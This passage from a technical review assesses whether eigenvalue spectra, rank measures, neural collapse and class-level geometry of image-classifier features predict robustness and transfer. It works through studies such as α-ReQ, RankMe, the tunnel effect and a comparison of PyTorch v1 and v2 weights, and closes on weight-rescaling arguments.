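This sum is finite only if a is greater than 3. Below that, the finest waves dominate, and two almost identical angles can produce very different responses. In d dimensions, many more waves have similar frequencies, so the nth wave has a frequency of only about n^(1/d). The sum becomes Σ n^(2/d − a), which is finite if a is greater than 1 + 2/d, or 3 when d = 1.

Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, used this model to show that a non-smooth code need not work badly. They calculated the Fisher information, which limits how precisely any decoder can recover the stimulus. If noise of variance σ₁² affects the angle and noise of variance σ₀² affects each neuron, the information is S/(σ₀² + σ₁²S). It falls as the spectrum becomes steeper than the critical exponent. For flatter spectra, S is infinite and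 the information stays at its maximum of 1/σ₁². A good decoder can rely on the coarse waves and ignore the fine ones. The critical exponent becomes the best choice only when the model also penalizes the neurons' energy use, and an artificial network has no obvious need to save that energy.

The measurement is also in doubt. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that the original method of separating signal from noise underestimates the exponent. With a new estimator and the same seven recordings, they obtained a broken power law, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 for the rest, neither of which is 1. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), also reports the break.

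Evidence from other species is of mixed quality. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found an exponent near 1 in macaques, but they analysed only 166 neurons and used the original method. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues for power-law codes in people. Power laws may well be common in visual cortex, but the case for an exponent of exactly 1 is weaker than it seemed when machine-learning researchers adopted that value.

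### Imposing the spectrum on a network

A correlation in mice cannot show that the spectrum causes robustness, so Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, forced artificial networks to have 1/n feature spectra and tested them with adversarial attacks. These attacks use the network's gradients to calculate a very small change to an image that is meant to cause an error. They are a different problem from fog on a photograph or a new set of classes.

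They added a penalty to the training loss. For each eigenvalue λ_n from the tenth onward, they compared it with a target γ_n proportional to 1/n and charged

(λ_n/γ_n − 1)² + max(0, λ_n/γ_n − 1).

The second term penalizes slow decay more than fast decay. The penalty is 2 for an eigenvalue at twice its target and 0.25 for one at half its target.

All the networks learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a simple dataset. With one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, the penalized network resisted two standard attacks much better than an ordinary one, although it had never trained on attacked images. Its features also had a much higher effective dimension, meaning that their variance was spread over more directions. This result fits poorly with the smoothness argument, according to which a spectrum that is too flat makes a network fragile.

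A deeper network can be fragile even when its last layer has a good spectrum, so an evaluator who measured only that layer could miss the problem. Nassar and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. Imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer alone did not make the network more robust, but imposing it on all three layers did. In a convolutional network, imposing it on the last layer alone was enough. When they whitened the middle layer of the fully connected network, which flattened that layer's spectrum, the network became more fragile, and restoring a 1/n tail in the last layer did not make it robust again.

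They also compared their penalty with Jacobian regularization, which directly discourages the loss from changing when the input changes slightly. Jacobian regularization protected better against attacks than the spectral penalty did, and the resulting networks did not have 1/n spectra. On images with random noise, the gap narrowed, and the spectral penalty did better among the convolutional networks. The experiment supports a causal effect of the spectrum on robustness in small networks on an easy task, but also shows that a network can be robust without a 1/n spectrum.

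A single exponent may also obscure the part of the spectrum that matters for robustness. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) finds broken power laws in artificial networks too, and links the weak robustness of ordinarily trained networks to slow decay in the second part of the spectrum.

### Benign overfitting

Another argument for an exponent near 1 came from statistics. A model that fits noisy labels perfectly can still predict well, even though it has memorized the noise. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) worked out when this happens in linear regression with more input dimensions than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the labels exactly, and the paper studies the set with the smallest norm. Overfitting is benign if these weights still predict almost as well as the best possible linear rule.

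For this to happen, the data must have many weak directions that hardly matter for prediction, far more of them than there are examples. The rule can then spread the memorized noise so thinly across them that it barely affects a new prediction. The exact condition uses two soft counts of the directions that remain after setting aside the k largest eigenvalues:

r_k = Σ_{i>k} λ_i / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

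Here r_k is the stable-rank formula for centred features and R_k is the participation ratio, both applied to the tail of the spectrum. For n examples, let k be the smallest number at which r_k reaches a fixed multiple of n. For a fixed spectrum with finite total variance, overfitting is benign if k/n and n/R_k both go to zero as n grows.

For an infinite sequence of eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−a) · [ln(i+1)]^(−β), overfitting is benign only if a = 1 and β > 1. If a > 1, r_k is about k/(a − 1), so k must grow in proportion to n and k/n does not approach zero. If a = 1 and β > 1, r_k is about k·ln k/(β − 1), and the extra logarithm lets k grow more slowly than n. In the remaining cases, the total variance is infinite.

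The logarithm matters, although people who cite this result often shorten it to "the exponent must be 1". The plain spectrum 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has β = 0 and fails the condition because its sum is infinite. A spectrum with β = 2 satisfies it. On logarithmic axes, however, the slope of that spectrum is about 1.43 near the hundredth eigenvalue and 1.29 near the thousandth, so a straight line fitted to that part of the spectrum would not give an exponent of 1.

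The narrow condition also applies only in infinitely many dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign for a much wider range of spectra when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Real networks have finitely many features, and they learn those features, whereas the theorem takes the inputs as given. When a linear probe has more training images than features, as it often does, it usually cannot fit noisy labels exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply.

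The assumptions about the data matter as well. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that, for rules that minimize other norms, switching from Gaussian to non-Gaussian data can determine whether benign overfitting occurs. The theorem also assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data, and a change in the test data's covariance changes the error. The theorem is therefore a reason to examine the decay of feature spectra, but it doesn't imply that a network that transfers well will have a particular exponent.

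### The two theorems behind α-ReQ

In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) combined the biological and statistical ideas into a practical proposal. They argued that the best features have a decay exponent around 1, and supported this with two theorems about training a linear readout by gradient descent.

The first theorem gives a reason to avoid steep spectra. Each gradient descent step reduces the remaining error along a feature direction by a fraction proportional to that direction's eigenvalue. Training becomes unstable if the step size is too large for the largest eigenvalue, so the direction with the smallest eigenvalue needs about λ_1/λ_N steps. If λ_i ∝ i^(−a), that is N^a steps for N training examples.

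The second gives a reason to avoid flat ones. It bounds the error on new data by a multiple of the share of variance in the tail,

r_d = Σ_{i≥d} i^(−a) / Σ_{i≥1} i^(−a),

and this share grows as a falls. The table gives both quantities for 1,000 examples and 1,000 directions, counting the tail from direction 101.

| Decay exponent a | Training time, N^a | Share of variance in the tail |
|---|---|---|
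| 0.5 | 32 | 70% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

Neither theorem singles out an exponent of 1. The smallest possible exponent is best under the first and the largest under the second, so the best compromise depends on how long the readout trains. Both results also describe limits that may not matter in practice, because a readout can predict well long before it has learned the weakest directions, and a loose upper bound on the error does not mean the error is large. Agrawal and colleagues also simulated regression on Gaussian data with power-law spectra and found the lowest test error near a = 1, but here too they fixed the amount of training.

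### Tests on nine networks

The main evidence for α-ReQ comes from three VGGs, three ResNets and three vision transformers, all trained to classify ImageNet images. Agrawal and colleagues passed images from STL10, an object recognition dataset, and MIT67, an indoor scene recognition dataset, through each network. They estimated the exponent at several layers and trained a linear readout on each layer's features. They also compared ResNet-50s trained in four ways, one with labels and three without.

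Accuracy was generally highest where the exponent was near 1. For STL10, the text gives the same correlation between exponent and accuracy, −0.922, for exponents above 1 and for exponents below 1. If accuracy peaks near 1, the correlation should be negative above 1 but positive below it, so the second figure is inconsistent with the claim. The earlier preprint, *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, contains the same sentence, but its figure caption gives different values.

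| Dataset | Correlation, exponents above 1 | Correlation, exponents below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | −0.922 | +0.493 |
| MIT67 | −0.667 | +0.708 |

The second −0.922 is therefore almost certainly a copying error. The signs in the captions support the Goldilocks zone, but on STL10 the relationship is much weaker below 1 than above 1.

The correlations are also less useful for choosing between networks than they appear, because they pool layers of different depths. In every network, deeper layers had both higher accuracy and exponents closer to 1, so depth alone could produce much of the correlation. A developer usually wants to compare the final layers of several finished networks, and in this study those all had exponents near 1. Comparing exponents above and below 1 also largely means comparing architectures, since most VGG and ResNet layers fell below 1 and most transformer layers above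 it.

On MIT67, the ResNets trained with labels did not follow the trend. The preprint attributes this to features that lack information relevant to recognizing scenes, and limits its claim to features that contain relevant information. That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the method as a warning, because an evaluator would need labels to check whether the features contain that information, and the method is supposed to make labels unnecessary.

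Agrawal and colleagues call these tests "out-of-distribution", meaning that they use a new dataset and train a new readout. Their results, like other probe results, therefore concern the reuse of features, not the failure of a deployed classifier. They also computed the exponents from images in the new datasets, so anyone using the method this way must already have unlabelled examples of the unfamiliar data.

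The preprint also includes one test of robustness to mislabeled training data. The team fine-tuned the later layers of three ResNet-50s on STL10 after making 15% of the training labels wrong. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.2% for the network originally trained with labels. The two originally trained without labels had exponents closer to 1 and lost less accuracy, falling from 91.8% to 88.5% and from 88.8% to 85.6%. The three networks differ in their whole training method, so the exponent is only one possible explanation for the smaller drops.

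### Choosing between training runs

α-ReQ has a stronger case as a tool for tuning self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. In a common form, the network sees two altered versions of each photograph and learns to give them matching features. It could do this trivially by giving every image nearly the same features, a failure called collapse. A method called Barlow Twins prevents collapse by penalizing correlations between different features. If the penalty is too weak, the spectrum becomes steep, and if it is extremely strong, all the eigenvalues become equal and a falls to 0.

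Agrawal and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10 and STL10, varying the strength of the penalty, the learning rate and the size of the projector, a small network added on top during training. Training loss did not separate the good runs from the bad ones, but the exponent correlated closely with test accuracy. The main results were in-distribution, with similar trends on other data. This study is fairer evidence than the comparison of nine networks because it varies the settings of one design.

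Computing the exponent was also about 15 times faster than training a linear probe. On one A100 graphics processor, it took 3 seconds rather than 48 for CIFAR-10, and 4 minutes rather than 58 for ImageNet. However, the selection procedure still trains probes on some of the runs to locate the Goldilocks zone, then skips runs that fall outside it. According to *α-ReQ*, a summary from Mila, the Montreal institute where several of the researchers worked, this reduces the number of probes from M×H to M×log(H), for M models trained in parallel over H rounds. A developer with no labels could not follow the procedure, because training the probes requires them.

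### RankMe

RankMe does not require a power law. Garrido and colleagues reasoned that a linear readout cannot create directions that its input lacks. Let Z be the feature matrix, Y the matrix of correct labels and P = ZW + 1bᵀ the readout's predictions, where 1 is a column of ones and b holds a constant for each class. The rank of P is at most the rank of Z plus one, and a classical theorem on approximating matrices gives

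‖Y − P‖² ≥ Σ_{r>R} σ_r(Y)²,

where R is the rank of P and σ_r(Y) is the rth singular value of Y. Suppose there are 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and each row of Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. All ten squared singular values are then 100. Features of rank 3 allow predictions of rank 4 at most, so the squared error is at least 600 out of a total of 1,000.

The argument is less decisive for classification, where only the highest score matters. Ten tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle occupy just two dimensions, yet a linear classifier can tell them all apart. A higher rank makes separation easier but isn't necessary. The theory also covers only training accuracy, and Garrido and colleagues used experiments to extend it to new data. They found that training and test accuracy rose together, and that a network with a higher rank on ImageNet also had a higher rank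 on other datasets, with correlations above 0.99. The link was less clear for StanfordCars, whose images overlap little with ImageNet. RankMe is closer to a real forecast than α-ReQ's main tests because it can be computed from the training images alone.

The original validation of RankMe, published in 2023, tested 110 ResNet-50s on 11 datasets, including satellite images, food and cars. The networks had been trained on ImageNet with five self-supervised methods. Within each method, networks with a higher RankMe generally had higher probe accuracy. The study also compared training settings chosen using RankMe with those chosen using α-ReQ or ImageNet's labels. The table gives the chosen networks' accuracy in percent, first on ImageNet and then averaged over the other datasets.

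| Setting chosen | With labels | α-ReQ | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 59.7 / 55.3 | 59.6 / 55.5 | 59.6 / 55.5 |
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7 / 55.3 | 36.2 / 48.0 | 59.7 / 55.3 |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9 / 54.7 | 51.5 / 56.9 | 56.5 / 56.4 |
| DINO, student temperature | 64.8 / 60.6 | 53.3 / 52.6 | 64.8 / 60.6 |

In five of the study's nine settings, α-ReQ beat RankMe on the other datasets by at most half a point, but in two it trailed by 7 or 8 points. The comparison used the projector's outputs, which somewhat disadvantages α-ReQ because, as Garrido and colleagues report, these outputs do not follow the power law it assumes. They also deliberately varied settings that affect the rank, which makes a relationship with rank easier to find. A 2026 comparison of 260 vision models provides a broader test.

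RankMe and α-ReQ both rate a collapsed network poorly, but they differ on very flat spectra. RankMe gives its best score to the network with the highest rank, while under α-ReQ features can be spread too evenly. The 2023 results give α-ReQ some support, since a few networks with full rank performed badly and the best VICReg network on StanfordCars did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues therefore call a high rank necessary but not sufficient.

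### Shuffled features

Agrawal and colleagues use a thought experiment to show the same limit of their own method. They imagine shuffling the feature vectors of a network with excellent features among the images, so that a picture of a dog might get the vector that belonged to a truck. The set of vectors doesn't change, so its covariance matrix, exponent and rank stay the same. But the vectors are no longer related to the labels, and a linear readout can do no better than chance on new images. A good exponent therefore doesn't guarantee good features. The same is true of RankMe and any other number computed only from the feature spectrum.

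They still claim that exponents outside the Goldilocks zone are associated with worse performance. The shuffling argument doesn't establish this, and a strict version of the claim is false. Stretching or squeezing the feature cloud along its axes can give it almost any spectrum, but a linear readout can undo the change by adjusting its weights, so the best achievable accuracy stays the same. Gradient descent may take much longer to reach it, though. A network therefore needs testing even if its exponent is good, and a poor exponent is a reason to test it more closely.

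## The case for measuring the geometry of each class

Shuffling feature vectors among images leaves the spectrum of the whole cloud unchanged, but it mixes vectors from different classes, so a measure computed for each class would change. Chou and colleagues argue for markers that describe each class's cloud of feature vectors and give most weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart. These markers require labels, but only for familiar data. Their main finding, on class shift, is that among networks with similar accuracy on their training classes, those that compress each class into fewer dimensions tend to have features that are less useful for new classes.

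### Neural collapse

Researchers already knew that classifiers compress their classes. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied image classifiers trained beyond the point where they stop making errors on the training set. The feature vectors of each class converge on their average, the class mean. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean, with the widest possible equal angles between them (about 96° for ten classes). The readout's weights line up with the class means, and the network in effect assigns each input to the nearest class mean. Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse.

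Complete collapse would remove all variance within each class, so ten equally common classes would become ten points. Once centred, these points would span nine directions, with equal variance along each. The strict rank, effective rank and participation ratio of all the features together would therefore be 9, however wide the layer.

Real networks only approach this state. A common measure of how close they come is

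NC1 = (1/P) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where P is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the feature vectors around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and Σ_B⁺ is its pseudoinverse. A small NC1 means strong collapse.

Collapse can ruin a network's features for another task without reducing accuracy on the original one. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) describes an extreme case. Layers added to any ten-class classifier can replace its features with a code for its decision, 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The classifier's predictions and accuracy stay the same, but every input then has one of only ten feature vectors. A linear probe for a hundred new classes could predict at most ten of them, so its accuracy could not exceed 10% if the classes were equally common. This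 collapse would be detectable from the class clouds but not from in-distribution accuracy.

Hui and colleagues also found that in ordinary training, more collapse on the training set sometimes went with worse transfer. They found collapse on the training images but not on the test images. A larger training set weakened collapse on the training images and strengthened it on the test images, so a collapse score means little unless we know which of the two it was measured on.

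Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) take a more favourable view in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, arguing that collapse extends to classes the network has never seen and that this explains why a new classifier can learn those classes from a few examples. In a follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), new classes collapsed more tightly as the number of training classes grew, and accuracy with few examples also improved. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that the theory needs many training classes and many examples of each.

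The two sides may be describing different situations. A network trained on many classes can gather the images of a new class into a tight cluster, which helps when the new classifier has only a handful of images to learn from. A network trained on ten classes is less likely to separate things that those classes don't distinguish. Chou and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on ten classes and gave their probes full training sets, conditions in which compression is more likely to do harm.

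### The tunnel effect

Compression can start well before the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, attached a linear probe to each layer of trained image classifiers. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. Through the tunnel, the numerical rank of the features fell to about ten, the number of classes. (The numerical rank is the number of singular values of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest one.)

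They then trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels. In the VGG, adding training images without adding classes did not change the tunnel's length. The deeper layers also lost most of their rank within the first 75 training updates and never regained it. An evaluator who treated low rank in those layers as a warning would therefore see that warning almost from the start of an ordinary, successful run.

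*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed that the tunnel effect depends heavily on the training data. The team trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. For each new dataset, they divided the probe accuracy at the penultimate layer by the accuracy at the best layer. Averaged across the new datasets, 39 networks retained less than 80% of their best accuracy, while four retained at least 95%. Training on more classes, on larger images and on randomly cropped and flipped images all weakened the tunnel effect. Cropping and flipping alone raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. Among widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. Harun and colleagues warn against generalizing from small datasets such as CIFAR-10.

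Some evidence suggests that reducing collapse improves transfer. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained a 17-layer VGG on 100 ImageNet classes, with extra layers designed to collapse and a penalty that kept the earlier layers from collapsing. When they also replaced batch normalization, a standard method of rescaling activations, with an alternative, NC1 in the earlier layers rose from 1.40 to 2.18. The average error of probes on eight other datasets fell from 52% to 42%, while the error on the original classes stayed between 12% and 13%. The new normalization may have helped transfer in other ways, because batch normalization relies on statistics that differ for unfamiliar data.

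The same study found that, across the layers of a VGG, stronger collapse correlated with worse transfer (−0.60) but better detection of unfamiliar inputs (0.77). Tight class clouds leave empty space between them, and an image of an unknown object is more likely to land there. This trade-off matters for safety because a developer who chose a network for its spread-out class clouds might get features that are easier to reuse but a system that is worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

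These studies mostly compared layers within one network. Chou and colleagues investigated whether the same quantities can rank finished networks, which someone choosing between them needs to know.

### Critical dimension and its three factors

Their preferred measures come from a framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which starts from how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes. GLUE projects a layer's feature vectors onto a randomly chosen subspace with fewer dimensions. If the classes are compact and far apart, a flat boundary can still separate the projected classes when few dimensions remain. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions in which separation succeeds with a probability of at least one half.

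GLUE splits this number into factors:

N_crit = P·D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²)).

P is again the number of classes. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies, counting only variation that affects classification. The effective radius R is the size of this variation relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin. The utility Ψ, between 0 and 1, is low if the network has compressed its classes without making them correspondingly easier to separate. Ψ goes to zero if the class clouds shrink to points.

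The weighting by relevance works as follows.

1. Draw a random direction t in feature space.
2. Treat each class as a solid region, the smallest one without dents that contains all its feature vectors. From each region select one point, called an anchor point, so that together the anchor points capture as much of t as possible.
3. Repeat for many random directions. Points that constrain the boundary between classes come up often, and points deep inside a class rarely do.
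4. Split each anchor point into the average anchor point of its class, which serves as the class's centre, and a deviation from it.

Like GLUE, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) relies on a few critical points. It uses them to find the single best boundary, whereas GLUE averages over many random projections.

Three averages then give all the measures. Let A be the average squared length of the part of t that lies in the span of the anchor points, which equals N_crit according to the theory. Let B be the same quantity for the deviations alone, and let C be a version of B that shrinks as the class centres move further out. The definitions are D = B/P, R² = C/(B − C) and Ψ = C/A. It follows that 1 + R⁻² = B/C, and so

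P·D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²)) = B / ((C/A)·(B/C)) = A.

The formula is therefore an identity that divides one number into parts, so predictions about new classes have to come from experiments.

Two published versions of MobileNet, an image classifier, show how compression affects the original task. For pairs of ImageNet classes, one version has D = 13.07 and Ψ = 0.956, and the other has D = 10.06 and Ψ = 0.924. If both had a radius of 1, their critical dimensions would be about 13.7 and 10.9. The second version is more compressed, separates the known classes in fewer dimensions, and is more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues hypothesize that the variation it has discarded would have been useful for other classes.

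Of these measures, only the class-level participation ratio is strictly spectral, because it uses only the eigenvalues of each class's covariance matrix. D, R and Ψ also depend on where the classes lie relative to one another, which can't be determined from eigenvalues alone. If the participation ratio predicted transfer equally well, an evaluator could skip computing D, R and Ψ.

### The CIFAR-10 sweep

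Chou and colleagues trained ResNets, VGGs and three other kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each architecture they trained up to 48 networks, combining four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random starting points. They trained the five main architectures with both SGD and AdamW, two standard training algorithms. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They measured transfer by the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-100 or, in two cases, on ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR's size.

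This produced 16 sets of networks, each with one architecture, one training algorithm and one new dataset. The table shows the correlation between each marker, measured on CIFAR-10 test images, and probe accuracy. The last column is a simple average over the 16 sets.

| Marker | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Utility | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
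| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Distance within classes | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 | −0.15 |

Positive correlations mean that networks with lower dimension and utility transferred worse. One sentence on Chou and colleagues' conference poster wrongly states that larger values indicate failure, but the poster's correlations agree with the paper. An earlier version of the study, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, also agrees with the paper.

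The participation ratio did nearly as well as the effective dimension in 12 of the 16 sets, where the two correlations were within 0.06 of each other. But for VGG-19 and EfficientNet trained with AdamW, its correlations were only 0.24 and 0.20, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for the effective dimension. Weighting the points by their relevance to classification seems to make the marker more dependable, though a class-level spectrum alone provides much of the information. The average distance between feature vectors of the same class, which requires no eigenvalues, had a positive correlation in every set.

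Test accuracy did badly because its correlation with transfer to CIFAR-100 changed sign between sets of networks. Among the VGG-19s trained with SGD, the correlation was −0.96, the strongest of any marker in any set, and networks that were more accurate on CIFAR-10 had worse features for the new classes. Among the ResNet-18s trained with AdamW, it was +0.76. Accuracy could thus be highly informative within a set, but a developer without data from the new classes would not know whether higher accuracy meant better or worse transfer. The effective dimension's correlation with transfer had the same sign in every set, which is the best argument for using it.

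However, the sweep offered favourable conditions, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and tiny images, which Harun and colleagues had found to produce strong tunnels. Each correlation also compares networks of one design, so the results do not give a threshold that applies to all architectures. A higher dimension is not always better, since untrained networks have very high-dimensional class clouds but poor features. Chou and colleagues limit their claim to trained networks with comparable accuracy on familiar data.

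### Two sets of ImageNet weights

A harder test used networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights, v1 and v2, for each of 20 architectures, and v2 always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that the set with higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better, but they made a prediction only when both differences exceeded the combined standard errors. They then compared the two sets using linear probes on nine datasets, including images of pets, aircraft and skin lesions.

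They report that 92 of 126 predictions were right, or 73%, whereas choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. These percentages have different denominators. The 126 predictions are nine for each of the 14 architectures in the paper's table, although its text refers to 15 architectures with a prediction. The poster includes the missing architecture, a ResNeXt with five correct predictions out of nine, which would bring the total to 97 of 135, or 72%. The figure for choosing by accuracy, 37.22%, matches 67 of 180, so it appears to cover all 20 architectures. On the 126 comparisons in the table, choosing by accuracy was right 40 times, or 32%.

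That makes the marker look even better, but accuracy is a weak baseline here because it always favours v2, which usually lost. Always choosing v1 would have worked almost as well as using the marker.

| Rule | 11 convolutional networks | 3 vision transformers | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dimension and utility | 80 of 99 | 12 of 27 | 92 of 126 (73%) |
| Always v1 | 73 of 99 | 12 of 27 | 85 of 126 (67%) |
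| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 26 of 99 | 14 of 27 | 40 of 126 (32%) |

The marker's entire lead over the "always v1" rule comes from a Wide ResNet, the only architecture on which their predictions differ. The marker predicted that v2 would do better, which was correct on eight of nine datasets. The 126 comparisons are far from independent, since each network appears nine times and eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets. When each architecture is counted once, the marker correctly predicted which weights won on most datasets for 12 of the 14, and "always v1" did so for 11.

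The marker may have been informative even where it made no prediction. If the 37% covers all 20 architectures, v2 won 27 of the 54 comparisons missing from the table. The older weights therefore had no overall advantage in the group where the marker mostly made no prediction, but a clear advantage where it made one. Always predicting v1 would have been right in at most 62% of all 180 comparisons.

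Differences in training could also explain the results. Chou and colleagues list label smoothing among the changes that often distinguish v2 from v1. Label smoothing trains a network to be slightly less than fully certain of the correct class, and Harun and colleagues note that it intensifies neural collapse. It could therefore both lower the dimension of the class clouds and harm transfer. The harm may well come from this compression, in which case the marker is measuring the right thing. But a developer who knew that one set of weights had been trained with label smoothing could have guessed which set would transfer worse without measuring any geometry.

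The marker performed worst on the vision transformers. Their v1 weights combine a network pretrained on other images with a readout for ImageNet, while their v2 weights come from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet, so the two versions aren't an old and a new recipe here. Fine-tuning lowered the effective dimension of all three transformers, so the marker favoured v1 each time, but v1 transferred better in only 12 of 27 comparisons. ViT-L/16 had the largest drop in the table, from 9.56 to 6.49, yet its v2 weights transferred better to five of the nine datasets, including aircraft, where they scored 56% against 45% for v1.

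The table also shows why an evaluator cannot compare these values across architectures. MobileNet's v1 weights have the highest effective dimension in the table, 13.07, but a probe accuracy of 53% on a dataset of car models. The largest transformer's v1 weights have a dimension of 9.89 and reach 85% on the same dataset.

Chou and colleagues also tried other class-level markers, alone and in pairs, which were right between 62% and 76% of the time. Some slightly outperformed effective dimension with utility, and the researchers do not claim to have found the best marker. They also fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, starting from each set of weights. The v1 networks sometimes learned faster, but both versions ended at a similar level. The marker therefore applies mainly to frozen features, and its warning is less useful once a developer has enough data and computing power to retrain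 the network.

### Corrupted images and shortcuts

The marker did not carry over to corruption shift. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks, with their original readouts, on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the same images. In-distribution test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on the corrupted images, although it did not work in every case. The geometric measures behaved differently across corruption types.

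This result makes sense if compression harms transfer by discarding information about other classes. A network can recognize a dog through fog without features that distinguish an apple from a tractor, as long as the fog doesn't push the dog's feature vector across a boundary. Compact, well-separated classes may even help prevent that. An evaluator who expects bad weather or a poor camera would therefore do better to start with ordinary test accuracy, while one who plans to reuse the features for new classes has more reason to measure the class clouds.

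Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension and utility may also reveal shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, because a network that relies on a few convenient cues uses fewer features. They did not test this on data with known spurious cues, and they leave a rigorous connection to future work. The link could easily fail because backgrounds vary a great deal. A network that relied only on the scenery behind the cows might have a high-dimensional cloud for the class and still misclassify a cow on a beach.

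## The case that weight spectra do not track what a network does

Unlike class-level markers, weight spectra are computed without data, so they may not reflect the network's behaviour at all. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) argues that they don't. A workshop version, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*, appeared in 2025.

They argue that a measure of generalization should hardly change when a network's function hardly changes, yet measures based on weight spectra can change enormously in that case. They conclude that these measures carry no information about generalization, and that any link between the two is spurious. Laurent Dinh and colleagues argued the same way in 2017 against the idea that networks generalize well when their loss rises slowly around the trained weights.

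Two networks that give the same answer to every input generalize equally well, so the first premise holds for anything meant to explain generalization. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalization measures, reports that small changes in training can alter what several popular measures predict, including the spectral and Frobenius norms, even when accuracy is stable.

However, a measure can be useful for prediction without explaining what a network does. The density exponent could predict quality among networks trained in the usual way, even if someone could change it without changing a network's answers. Similarly, a car's mileage helps a buyer predict faults, although winding back the odometer repairs nothing. But the buyer has to trust that the seller has not tampered with the odometer, and anyone relying on the exponent would have to trust the network's supplier in the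 same way.

### Rescaling the weights

For some measures, Mason-Williams and colleagues prove the second premise exactly. They consider a two-layer network

φ(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

and a positive number b. Because ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, ReLU(bz) = b · ReLU(z). Multiplying the first matrix by b and dividing the second by b therefore leaves every output unchanged:

(W₂/b) · ReLU(bW₁x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x).

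Multiplying the first layer's weights by b and dividing the second's by b makes every eigenvalue of the first layer b² times larger, since (bW₁)ᵀ(bW₁) = b²W₁ᵀW₁, and every eigenvalue of the second b² times smaller. With b = 10, the first layer's largest eigenvalue grows a hundredfold. A single layer's spectral norm, Frobenius norm and scale-weighted exponent can therefore differ greatly between networks that compute the same function.

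The factor b² does not change the density exponent, because the estimate uses only the ratios λ_i/λ_min, in which b² cancels. The stable rank is unchanged for the same reason.

Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging over the two layers leads to the same conclusion. This is wrong for the logarithmic norms that Martin and colleagues used. Rescaling adds 2 log b to the first layer's log norm and subtracts 2 log b from the second's, so their average stays the same. However, the average α̂ changes by (α₁ − α₂) · log b. If the exponents are 3 and 4 and b is 10, α̂ falls by 1 in base-10 logarithms.

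Mason-Williams and colleagues have no proof for the density exponent and rely on experiments instead. But the exponent escapes only because b rescales all the neurons equally. A ReLU network also allows a different factor for each neuron. If D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, then

(W₂D⁻¹) · ReLU(DW₁x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x).

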